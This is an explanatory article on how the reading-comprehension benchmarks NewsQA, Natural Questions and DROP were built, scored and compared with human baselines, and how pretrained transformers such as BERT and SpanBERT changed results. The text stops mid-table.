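# How fast reading-comprehension benchmarks saturated after pretrained transformers: NewsQA, Natural Questions and DROP

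## What do these benchmarks ask, and how are answers scored?

Machine reading comprehension is the branch of natural language processing in which a computer answers questions about a text. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts, questions and human answers. Anyone can run a system on the questions and compare its answers with the human ones. NewsQA (2016), Natural Questions (2019) and DROP (2019) are three such benchmarks in English.

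Some of these benchmarks appeared before a change in training method and others after it. In 2016, the usual system was a neural network that learned the task almost entirely from a benchmark's own training questions. In 2018, Google researchers published BERT, a model trained at length on plain text before it was trained on a benchmark's questions. Models built this way, known as pretrained transformers, raised scores quickly, though how quickly depended a good deal on what each benchmark asks and which answers it counts as correct.

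*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) represents each benchmark item as a triple (p, q, a) of a passage p, a question q about the passage, and an answer a. The system is a function f that should return a = f(p, q), including for new passages and questions. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford benchmark that set the pattern for many later ones, gives the example of a passage about the weather with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage mentions water vapor that "falls under gravity", and the reference answer, marked by a person, is "gravity". A stretch of text marked like this is a span, and a benchmark whose answers are all spans is extractive.

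Builders divide the triples into training, development and test sets. Researchers train their systems on the training set. They use the development set, whose answers are public, to compare versions of a system and choose its settings. The official score comes from the test set. A team that could see the test answers might tune its system to them, so many builders hide them. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, teams that want an official SQuAD score submit executable code, which runs on data they cannot read. Google took the same approach with Natural Questions, where a team uploads its system as a Docker container (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run).

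The results go on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by test score. Hiding the answers does not fully protect them. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), writing about the leaderboards for the search benchmark MS MARCO, point out that every submission leaks some information about the hidden set, and that the leaks add up over a long period, because the whole community sees each result before deciding what to try next.

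### Building the three datasets

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) contains 119,633 questions about 12,744 CNN articles, which were chosen at random from about 90,000. The researchers wanted questions that a keyword search could not answer, so they showed one group of paid online workers only an article's headline and CNN's summary points. Each worker wrote up to three questions about what the full text might contain. A second group read the whole article and highlighted the answer, or marked that the article did not give one. Where those readers disagreed, a third group chose among their answers.

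Some questions have no answer because the people who wrote them were guessing at the article's contents. Crowdworkers agreed that 9.5 percent of the questions were unanswerable and reached no agreement on another 4.5 percent. Trischler and colleagues excluded both groups from their experiments, which used 92,549 questions for training, 5,166 for development and 5,126 for testing. NewsQA as they scored it therefore does not test whether a system can recognize when an article doesn't answer a question.

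The remaining answers are often long, with unclear boundaries. Names of people make up 14.8 percent of them, whole clauses 18.3 percent and common noun phrases 22.2 percent. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a typical case from an article about Facebook's Like button. The question is "What does the like button allow?" and the reference answer is "Facebook to track people". The sentence in the article goes on to say where Facebook tracks them, so a careful reader could easily have highlighted a few more words.

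Natural Questions starts from people who actually wanted to know something. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, collected queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short period, filtered out most of those that were not questions, and kept the ones for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. An annotator then took about 80 seconds over each pair of question and page, in three steps:

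1. Decide, before seeing the page, whether the question is a clear request for a fact.
2. Mark the long answer, the first single element of the page that contains everything a reader needs to infer the answer. Most often this is a paragraph (73 percent) or a table (19 percent).
3. Mark the short answer inside it, usually a name or a few words, or else "yes" or "no".

Annotators could stop at any step. They found a long answer for 49 percent of the examples and a short one for 36 percent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the examples without a long answer because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of answering. A system therefore receives a question and an entire Wikipedia page, and must return a long answer, a short answer, or nothing.

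Natural Questions has 307,373 training examples with one annotation each, and 7,830 development examples and 7,842 hidden test examples with five each. NewsQA is split by article, so no article is used for both training and testing. Natural Questions is split by question, and 79 percent of the Wikipedia pages in its development set also appear in its training set. Systems can benefit from this overlap. A crude program that copied the annotation of the most similarly worded training question, without reading the page, scored 31.4 out of 100 on the long-answer test.

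Systems had already matched the human score on SQuAD when Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built DROP to be much harder. DROP stands for Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs, where "discrete reasoning" means operations such as adding, counting, sorting and comparing. The researchers searched Wikipedia for passages full of numbers, especially summaries of American football games and history articles, and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them. As a worker typed each question, BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2017, tried to answer it, and the worker could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong.

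One DROP passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many more dollars it sold for than that estimate. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", but the reference answer is 4300000, which doesn't appear in the passage. Numbers make up 66.1 percent of the answers in the training set, and 45 percent of the training questions have no answer that a system could highlight in the text. A model that can only extract text from the passage cannot get those questions right. Workers also had to discard any question that BiDAF could already answer, so DROP's low starting score was partly by design.

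DROP contains 96,567 questions, with 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 in a hidden test set used for a public leaderboard. Dua and colleagues split the questions by passage and collected at least two more answers for every development and test question.

### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD with two measures that NewsQA and DROP both adopted. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, once the scoring program has dropped capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives part marks. It treats both answers as bags of words, without regard to order, and combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer; recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. F1 is their harmonic mean:

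F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a question has several reference answers, the system gets the highest score its answer earns against any of them. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions. Papers report it as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.50 and 50 are the same score.

Trischler and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers that mean the same thing, "1996" and "in 1996". The clean-up does not remove prepositions such as "in", so EM is 0. If the reference is "in 1996" and the system returns "1996", precision is 1 because the system's one word is correct, and recall is 0.5 because it found one of the two reference words. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, and swapping the two answers does not change it. A Stanford project handout gives 66.67 percent for an equivalent case. Trischler and colleagues, however, print 0.5. This looks like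 a slip in the text, and it should not have affected their results, which they computed with SQuAD's official scoring program.

The example shows why F1 is higher than EM on NewsQA. When the answer is a clause, a system often finds the right place but stops a word early or late. Match-LSTM, one of the neural networks that Trischler and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 50.0 but an EM of only 34.9 on the test set.

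On DROP the gap between EM and F1 is much narrower, partly because Dua and colleagues changed the rule for numbers. In their first tests, BERT scored 29.5 EM and 32.7 F1. If the numbers in the system's answer and the reference answer do not match, F1 is zero, whatever other words they share. An answer of "44 yards" against a reference of "43 yards" therefore scores zero, whereas SQuAD's rule would give it half marks. DROP also has questions whose answer is a list, such as the names of three villages. For these, the scoring program pairs each item in the system's list with the reference item it most resembles and averages the F1 over the pairs.

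Natural Questions uses the name F1 for something else. No partial credit for shared words exists; an answer is right or wrong as a whole, and the harmonic mean comes in only at the level of the test set. The rule for a single question depends on how many of the five annotators found an answer:

- If at least two did, the system must give an answer, and it must coincide with one that some annotator marked.
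- If fewer than two did, the system must return nothing.

Precision is then the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions count as answerable, and a system answers 40 questions, 32 of them correctly. Its precision is 32/40, or 0.80, its recall is 32/50, or 0.64, and its F1 is 0.71. Giving no answer to an unanswerable question leaves both precision and recall unchanged, but giving a wrong answer lowers precision.

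The threshold of two annotators out of five comes from an experiment in which Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the same questions. When at least 40 percent of them marked a long answer, experts judged 114 of the 122 answers they checked to be correct, or at least defensible. The experiment also showed that annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. For a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, six annotators marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six marked more anatomical answers, and five thought the page held no adequate short answer. NewsQA would count "the lungs" and "lungs" as identical. Natural Questions counts them as different because it compares positions on the page, so a system's short answer must start and end exactly where at least one of the five annotators' answers does.

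All of these rules suit systems that highlight text better than large language models, which write their answers out. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight open-weight models answer questions from DROP and three similar datasets, and labeled 1,288 of the answers by hand as correct or incorrect. Those labels had a correlation of only 0.22 with EM and 0.40 with F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their correlation with the verdicts of a separate language model used as a judge was 0.85. Many answers failed to match because of trivial differences, such as "93.5%" against a reference of "93.5". On the DROP sample, Llama 3.1 70B had an EM of 34.2, while the best of the judges accepted 83.3 percent of its answers. These models had no training on the benchmark's answer format, so the figures are little guide to systems of 2019 that learned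 it from tens of thousands of examples. But when a language model answers in its own words, a low EM is weak evidence that it misread the passage.

### The MRQA versions

Many published scores for NewsQA, Natural Questions and DROP come from edited versions of the datasets. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that tested whether reading systems could handle kinds of data they had not trained on. The organizers put 18 datasets into one format. They required every answer to be a span of the passage and cut each passage off after 800 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They scored answers by matching strings, so a system got credit for the right words wherever in the passage it found them.

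| Dataset | What the MRQA version keeps | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Questions with an agreed answer | 74,160 | 4,212 | none |
| Natural Questions | Questions with a short answer; the long answer replaces the page | 104,071 | 12,836 | none |
| DROP | Questions whose answer is a span | none | 1,503 | 1,501 |

NewsQA changed least because questions without an agreed answer had already been set aside when the dataset was built. Its training set still shrank by about 18,000 questions, probably in part because the 800-token limit cuts off the end of long articles, along with any answers there.

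Natural Questions lost most of its difficulty because the system no longer has to search a page or decide whether to answer. It gets a passage of about 150 tokens that is certain to contain the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had measured how much this kind of help raises scores. Their baseline scored about 31 F1 on short answers under the full rules. It scored 40.4 on questions that had both a long and a short answer, where it didn't have to decide whether to respond, and higher still when it was also given the right passage.

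The MRQA conversion removed the arithmetic that DROP was designed to test. Dua and colleagues measured the large version of BERT at 30.1 EM on the original development set, while Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 61.5 on the MRQA version. Plotting both scores on one curve would show a doubling in two years, even though the model had not changed.

### Parity, saturation and stagnation

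A benchmark reaches human parity when a published system score first matches or exceeds the human score reported by the benchmark's creators. Systems can pass that score and still differ from one another by clear margins, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without reference to human performance. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are close together but may still be far below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model can bring the differences back. Saturation is harder to tell from stagnation in practice, because reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling, or of the noise in its scores, are rare.

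## What do the human scores measure?

The human score on NewsQA comes from four people outside the research team, whose answers the researchers compared with those of crowdworkers. Natural Questions has one score for a single annotator and another for the pooled answers of twenty. DROP's creators took the test themselves. These differences are large enough to affect whether a model counts as matching human performance.

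### NewsQA: four readers against the crowd

Trischler and colleagues gave four English speakers a total of 1,000 questions from the NewsQA development set and scored their answers as they would score a system's. The four averaged 69.4 F1 and 46.5 EM, so they marked exactly the same words as the crowdworkers less than half the time, even though at least two crowdworkers had agreed on the answer to each question.

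The 23-point gap between F1 and EM suggests that people, like systems, often chose roughly the right span but missed its exact boundaries. Some questions were also faulty. Of the 1,000 questions the researchers sorted by the reasoning required, 6.4 percent had no answer in the article, or no unique one. For example, one question was whose mother is moving to the White House, but the article refers to her as Barack Obama's mother-in-law and never names Michelle.

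The same four people then answered 1,000 questions from SQuAD. They scored 80.7 F1 and 65.0 EM, compared with published human scores of 90.5 and 80.3 for the same development set. The published scores came from comparing one crowdworker's answer to each question with the other crowdworkers' answers, while Trischler and colleagues brought in new people. They did not test what caused the drop of about ten points in F1. One likely reason is that crowdworkers who follow the same instructions pick up the same habits about how much text to highlight, and outsiders don't share them.

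The best single model published at the time scored 77.8 F1 on SQuAD, 12.7 points below the published human score of 90.5 but only 2.9 points below the new one. The NewsQA human score of 69.4 comes from the stricter procedure, so a system that passes it has met a lower standard than one that passes 90.5 on SQuAD, apart from any difference in how hard the questions are.

### Natural Questions: one annotator or twenty

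Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculated their human scores on examples that 25 people had annotated. They used five of each example's annotations as the reference answers, as in the ordinary test data. A single annotator, scored against those five, reached 73.4 F1 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones.

The remaining twenty annotations form a "super-annotator". If fewer than eight of the twenty people marked an answer, it returns nothing. Otherwise it returns their most common answer. This raises F1 to 87.2 on long answers and 75.7 on short ones.

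Voting improves long answers mostly in recall, which rises from 67.6 to 84.6, while precision rises from 80.4 to 90.0. One person may overlook a paragraph or judge it too strictly, and voting makes up for that. It helps even more on short answers, where people vary more in what they mark. For a typical question, 83 percent of the long answers people gave match the most popular one, compared with 64 percent of the short answers.

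The score of 87.2 comes from combining twenty votes, so no one person achieved it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat it as an effective upper bound for a trained model. On the dataset's page, Google calls the rounded scores, 87 and 76, the "human upper bound" and invites researchers to match "human performance". A system could still score higher, because twenty votes give only an estimate of what annotators in general would choose, and the system's estimate could be better.

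Few benchmark builders can afford a panel like this. *TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a similar test in 11 languages, used three annotations per question and scored each against the other two. The paper calls the result a "lesser estimate" of human performance and notes that pooling had raised the Natural Questions figure by around 15 points. Because Natural Questions has two human scores, a claim of parity is clear only if it states which one the system passed.

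### How a model can beat a single annotator

Kwiatkowski and colleagues warned from the start that a model trained on single annotations could outscore a single annotator. This is possible because the scoring rule requires an answer when at least two of the five reference annotators gave one.

Suppose 40 percent of annotators would mark a particular paragraph on a page as the answer to a question, and the other 60 percent would mark nothing. The chance that none of the five reference annotators marks the paragraph is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 0.259. Under the rule, the correct response is therefore no answer with a probability of 0.337, and the paragraph with a probability of 0.663.

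A sixth person takes the test and gives an honest opinion. This person has a 0.4 probability of marking the paragraph, and is then right 66.3 percent of the time, and a 0.6 probability of marking nothing, and is then right 33.7 percent of the time. The overall chance of being right is 0.4 × 0.663 + 0.6 × 0.337, or 46.7 percent. A model that has learned how often people answer questions of this kind can return the paragraph every time and be right 66.3 percent of the time.

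The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives the following chances of a correct response:

| Share of annotators who would mark the paragraph | One person's honest opinion | Best fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.2% | 73.7% (no answer) |
| 40% | 46.7% | 66.3% (paragraph) |
| 60% | 58.3% | 91.3% (paragraph) |
| 90% | 90.0% | almost 100% (paragraph) |

In this simplified case, where everyone who answers picks the same paragraph, the best policy is to answer whenever more than about 31 percent of annotators would. A model can estimate that share even though each training example has only one person's annotation. If 40 percent of annotators would answer a certain kind of question, then about 40 percent of thousands of similar examples will have a marked paragraph, and training pushes the model's estimated probability toward 0.4.

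In this example, the model and the person both identify the relevant paragraph, so the model's higher score does not reflect better reading. It scores higher because the rule rewards predicting what other people will mark, which the annotator was not asked to do. An annotator who knew the rule could probably make up much of the difference. When a system scores above 73.4 F1 on long answers, some of its lead may therefore come from predicting annotators' choices. This explanation is weaker for a system that scores above 87.2, because the super-annotator already benefits from knowing how people vote.

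### DROP: the creators take their own test

Dua and colleagues answered 560 questions from DROP's test set and scored 96.42 F1 and 94.09 EM. They write that they answered "collectively", which could mean they divided the questions among themselves or discussed the hard ones. The paper's abstract calls the result expert human performance.

The reason, given in a footnote, is that earlier researchers' method of holding out one crowdworker's answer and scoring it against the rest "underestimates human performance relative to systems". Suppose three people say which team won a game, and write "Seattle", "Seahawks" and "Seattle Seahawks". A system that returns "Seattle" matches one of the three references and gets full marks. If the person who wrote "Seattle" is held out, the same answer is scored against only the other two, and gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. The held-out method also counts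 crowdworkers' careless clicks as limits on human ability.

Dua and colleagues avoided both problems, but their method favors a high score because they had designed the task, knew its conventions, and had every reason to concentrate. Crowdworkers agreed with one another much less well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.74 overall and 0.62 for answers taken from the text. An ordinary crowdworker would probably have scored well below 96. DROP's human score is best read as what careful people can achieve when they know exactly what the test requires, and a system has almost no room to exceed it.

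### How precise are these numbers?

All of these scores come from samples of questions, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). DROP's EM of 94.09 on 560 questions has a standard error of 1.0 point. For the average F1 scores on NewsQA and DROP, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error, because scores with partial credit vary less than scores of only 0 or 1 with the same average.

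The human scores for Natural Questions need more caution. The 25-way annotations cover 302 examples, which gives the single annotator's long-answer score a standard error of about 2.5 points. But F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a question unanswered, so the score depends mostly on the examples that have an answer. Roughly half have a long answer, and fewer have a short one. Allowing for this smaller sample increases most of the standard errors, as the ranges below show.

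| Human score | Who answered | Questions | F1 | Rough standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Four English speakers | 1,000 | 69.4 | at most 1.5 |
| Natural Questions, long | Single annotator | 302 | 73.4 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Natural Questions, long | Super-annotator | 302 | 87.2 | about 2 |
| Natural Questions, short | Single annotator | 302 | 57.5 | 3 to 4 |
| Natural Questions, short | Super-annotator | 302 | 75.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
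| DROP | The benchmark's creators | 560 | 96.4 | at most 0.8 |

A one-point lead over people could be due to chance on all three benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least two standard errors before anyone relies on it, which is about 1.5 points on DROP, 3 on NewsQA, and 4 to 8 on Natural Questions, depending on the score. Systems add little uncertainty because they answer thousands of questions. These estimates don't account for the choice of people. Four other readers might have done better or worse on NewsQA, and we can't calculate by how much from the number of questions.

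NewsQA's results show how much the choice of questions matters. BARB, a neural network that Trischler and colleagues built, scored 70.9 F1 on SQuAD's full development set but 68.5 on the 1,000 questions that the four readers answered. Trischler and colleagues report a gap of 9.8 points between people and BARB on SQuAD, comparing people's score on the sample with BARB's on the full set. On the same questions, the gap is 12.2 points. Scoring people and systems on identical questions removes much of this noise, because a hard sample lowers both scores.

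Even so, sampling error affects the human scores less than the choice of method does. Sampling error amounts to a few points, whereas changing the procedure moved the SQuAD score by ten points, and pooling moved the Natural Questions scores by 14 and 18.

### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), brought such problems together in a broad critique of claims that language systems had overtaken people. They looked mainly at SQuAD and at SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of the SuperGLUE tasks, and on the two versions of SQuAD by 8.3 and 4.1 points of EM.

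Declerck and colleagues object that people and systems often take different tests. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test set. On one, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 out of 3,245. The method for computing human scores also varies between tasks, and between the two versions of SQuAD. The original used one person's answer, while SQuAD 2.0 took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poorly paid workers made less effort.

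Declerck and colleagues emphasize faulty reference answers. In one SuperGLUE item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A person can't foresee this, but a system can learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples. They cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, which kept only the items on which five annotators agreed. On those items, people's advantage over systems grew by more than 3 points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower than on the full test. This is the paper's best evidence that bad items can favor systems, because it compares the same systems with and without those items.

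The complaint about different tests applies directly to all three reading benchmarks, because people answered only a sample of the questions on each. Bad pay and low effort are unlikely to have affected DROP's human score. The argument about learned quirks applies more strongly to NewsQA, because its answers have uncertain boundaries and systems can learn from more than 90,000 examples of where crowdworkers drew them.

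Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman performance, but they concede in their limitations section that nobody can claim the opposite either. They considered systems available by early 2023. Better systems since then do not correct a badly measured human score, although a large enough lead over that score can make its flaws matter less.

The paper seems to have drawn no direct reply. An earlier work, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), offers a partial answer for tasks where annotators choose from a fixed set of labels. It uses several annotators' labels to compute the highest accuracy the average annotator could plausibly have, then compares this with a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher, the model beats the average annotator, even though nobody knows the true labels for certain. By this method,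 some published models may do so. However, the average annotator is a standard closer to the one behind the human score of 73.4 on Natural Questions than to the one behind the 87.2.

### Human baselines since 2025

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 117 people to answer 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks. Their responses matched the official answer 69.7 percent of the time on average. On a task that asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The nine benchmarks cover topics such as morality, humor and what other people believe, where disagreement is natural, so the average should not be applied to questions about a news article. The study does show that most people would reject some official answers.

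Some researchers also still test themselves to measure human performance, as DROP's creators did. *HUME* (2025) measured human performance on 16 datasets for text embedding, the conversion of texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. All the annotators were co-authors. They scored 81.2 percent, against 76.1 for the best language model doing the same annotation work. Flaws in a task's design often caused low agreement among the annotators.

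The clearest experiment on testing conditions is *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected people's answers to 960 questions about images under four sets of conditions. People were right 66.9 percent of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0 percent of the time when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models scored higher than people did under the harder conditions, and six scored higher than people did under the easier ones.

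Reading benchmarks don't limit people to an 80-millisecond view of the text, so the full 14 points overstate the risk for reading scores. But even among people with unlimited time, showing the question before the image as well as after it raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced image benchmarks. About half gave no human score, and another 28 percent gave one without saying how many people took part. NewsQA, Natural Questions and DROP are better documented than most of those benchmarks.

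Two 2026 papers differ on which people a human score should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues want to replace the single human score with a scale based on the whole world's population. A question's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated from test data. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from school tests and similar data. The scale can therefore be no better than the model's estimates for people who never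 took those tests.

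## What did pretraining change?

A 2016 attention-based reader and a fine-tuned BERT select the answer to an extractive question in the same way. Each scores every word of the passage both as the start and as the end of the answer, then returns the highest-scoring span. They differ in how they compute the representations used for scoring, and in how much text they have processed before training on the benchmark.

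### How an attention reader finds an answer

Match-LSTM is a convenient example because its parts are easy to separate. Trischler and colleagues ran it on NewsQA because it was simple to implement and did well on SQuAD, although better systems existed. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) illustrates the task with a passage about Nikola Tesla's schooling. The passage includes "The classes were held in German", and the question is "In what language were the classes given?"

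The system first replaces each word with a GloVe vector, a list of numbers computed in advance from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. Reading-comprehension systems in 2016 therefore already had some pretraining, but only for individual words. "German" has the same vector in every sentence, and training on the benchmark does not change it.

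An LSTM (long short-term memory) network encodes the passage one word at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. It produces a vector p_i for each passage word i that also reflects the words before it. The network processes the question separately, producing a vector q_j for each question word j.

**Matching.** A second LSTM goes through the passage again. At each passage word it compares that word with every word of the question, also taking into account its own state r_(i−1) from the previous step:

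g_ij = tanh(W_q q_j + W_p p_i + W_r r_(i−1) + b)

α_ij = exp(w · g_ij) / Σ_k exp(w · g_ik)

The matrices W and the vectors w and b are learned. The "attention" in the name refers to the weights α_ij, which add up to 1 for each passage word. At "German", a well-trained reader should put much of the weight on "language". The network then averages the question vectors using these weights, joins the average to p_i, and feeds the result into the LSTM to get r_i. Another pass, from right to left, includes information from the words after "German".

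**Pointing.** The last component uses the matched vectors to compute the probability that the answer starts at each position and then, given a start, the probability that it ends at each position. The probability of a span is the product of the two. Wang and Jiang also tried a version that picked the answer's words one by one. It reached 54.4 EM on SQuAD's development set, against 61.1 for the version that predicted only the start and end. Searching all spans of up to 15 words for the most probable one raised the 61.1 to 63.0.

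The smaller match-LSTM has about 882,000 parameters, apart from the fixed word vectors, and none of them is pretrained. The network can learn how a sentence expresses a cause, or which noun a pronoun refers to, only from the benchmark's own training questions. SQuAD and NewsQA each have fewer than 100,000 of these.

### How BERT finds an answer

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia before adapting it to any specific task. They selected 15 percent of the tokens at random and had the model predict them from the text on both sides. BERT splits rarer words into several tokens because its vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries. The researchers replaced 80 percent of the selected tokens with a blank and 10 percent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. This mixture kept the model from depending on blanks,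 which never appear in benchmark passages. They also trained the model to judge whether one stretch of text really followed another.

BERT is a transformer, a stack of 12 layers in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer uses self-attention, which recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the input. "German" therefore ends up with different vectors in "held in German" and "a German teacher".

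To answer a question, BERT takes the question and the passage as a single sequence, with a marker at the beginning and a separator after each part. Question words and passage words influence one another in every layer, so the model needs no separate matching network. Fine-tuning for extractive questions adds just two vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T_i is the final vector of token i, then

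P_start(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

This formula, the softmax, turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the start scores for "were", "held", "in" and "German" are 0, 0, 1 and 4, and ignore the rest of the passage. The exponentials are 1, 1, 2.7 and 54.6, so "German" has a start probability of 54.6/59.3, or 0.92. End probabilities are calculated the same way, using the end vector.

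The training loss for one question is −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e), where s and e are the correct positions. If the correct start has a probability of about 0.92 and the correct end 0.80, the loss is 0.08 + 0.22 = 0.30. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1. For a new question, BERT returns the span from i to j with the highest S · T_i + E · T_j, where j ≥ i. Match-LSTM's pointer is more elaborate because it takes the chosen start into account when predicting the end.

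In BERT-large, the vectors S and E together contain 2,048 numbers, compared with 340 million parameters in the pretrained network. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these values, but it starts from a model that already represents English text well. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune a model to 91.0 F1 on SQuAD in about half an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

The BERT paper also varied the pretraining tasks while keeping the text and the fine-tuning method constant. BERT-base scored 88.5 F1 on SQuAD's development set, and 87.9 without next-sentence prediction, the task of judging whether one passage follows another. A version trained instead to predict each word from the words to its left scored 77.8. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top raised its score to only 84.9. Most of BERT-base's advantage over the left-to-right model therefore came from learning to use the words on both sides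 during pretraining.

### Texts longer than 512 tokens

Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passages in the MRQA versions of Natural Questions and DROP average 153 and 243 words and mostly fit. NewsQA articles average 599 words even after MRQA truncated them, and their token counts are higher still.

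The usual solution is a sliding window. Fisch and colleagues, in the BERT baseline for their contest, moved a 512-token window along the passage in steps of 128 tokens and put the question at the front of each window. With a 10-token question and three markers, each window has room for 499 article tokens. For a 700-token article, the first window covers tokens 1 to 499, the second 129 to 627, and the third 257 to 700. An answer that one window cuts off will appear whole in another unless it is several hundred tokens long. But BERT processes each window separately, so it can't use a name in the first paragraph to interpret a pronoun in the last one if no window contains both.

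The system must also choose among the windows' answers. Softmax probabilities are a poor way to compare them, because they add up to 1 within each window, even one that does not contain the answer. Fisch and colleagues trained only on windows with an answer and returned the span with the highest raw score in any window, so the model was never trained to recognize when a window had no answer.

That practice matters more on the original Natural Questions, where the text is an entire Wikipedia page. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, needed about 30 windows for an average page, and about 98 percent of their training windows contained no answer. They kept one in 50 of these and trained the model to point to the opening marker whenever a window had nothing to find. The score of a span is then

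S · T_i + E · T_j − (S · T_0 + E · T_0)

where T_0 is the final vector of the opening marker. The subtraction measures how much better the span looks than no answer at all, which puts the windows on a common scale. If even the best span on the page scores below a threshold, the system can leave the question unanswered, as the Natural Questions rules sometimes require.

### Harder blanks

Later models kept BERT's network but changed its pretraining task. BERT hid word pieces independently, which made some blanks too easy to fill. If a tokenizer splits "Karlovac" into three pieces and only the middle one is hidden, the other two nearly reveal it. Whole-word masking hides every piece of a selected word, so the model has to rely on the surrounding sentence.

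In *SpanBERT*, Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) hid runs of several words. They point out that "Denver" is easy to guess when the next word is "Broncos", and much harder when both are missing. They drew each run's length from a geometric distribution, which favors short runs, and capped it at ten words, for an average of 3.8. They kept adding runs until they had hidden 15 percent of the text.

SpanBERT has two training objectives. One is BERT's own, to predict each hidden token x_i from its own final vector. The other, the span-boundary objective, predicts the same token from the two visible tokens on either side of the run, plus a vector for the token's position within it. If "an American football game" is missing after "Super Bowl 50 was", the model must recover "football" from the vector for "was", the vector for the first word after the gap, and the information that it is looking for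 the third missing word. Joshi and colleagues add the two losses:

L(x_i) = −log P(x_i | token's own vector) − log P(x_i | boundary vectors and position)

The second term trains the model to store information about a phrase in the vectors at its edges. Extractive question answering also uses the edges of a phrase, but S and E score the first and last words inside the answer, while SpanBERT is trained on the words just outside the phrase.

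Joshi and colleagues separated these changes from the effects of better tuning by comparing SpanBERT with their careful reproduction of BERT. SpanBERT scored 2.9 F1 points higher on average across five MRQA datasets. Dropping next-sentence prediction and training on one long stretch of text at a time accounted for 1.1 points, while span masking and the boundary objective accounted for 1.8. The same two steps added 0.9 and 1.7 points on NewsQA, and 1.3 and 0.7 on Natural Questions. NewsQA has only about 2,100 test questions, so a gain below one point could easily be noise, and the consistency across datasets is better evidence than any single difference.

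### Twenty approaches under the same conditions

Published scores reflect these improvements as well as differences in data, tuning and the use of several models at once. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) removed much of that variation in *Can Small and Synthetic Benchmarks Drive Modeling Innovation?* They trained and tested 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020, ten attention readers and ten pretrained transformers, separately on each benchmark. For every combination, they tried the settings used for SQuAD and five others drawn at random. They used the MRQA versions of NewsQA, Natural Questions and DROP.

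| EM | BiDAF | SpanBERT-large | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
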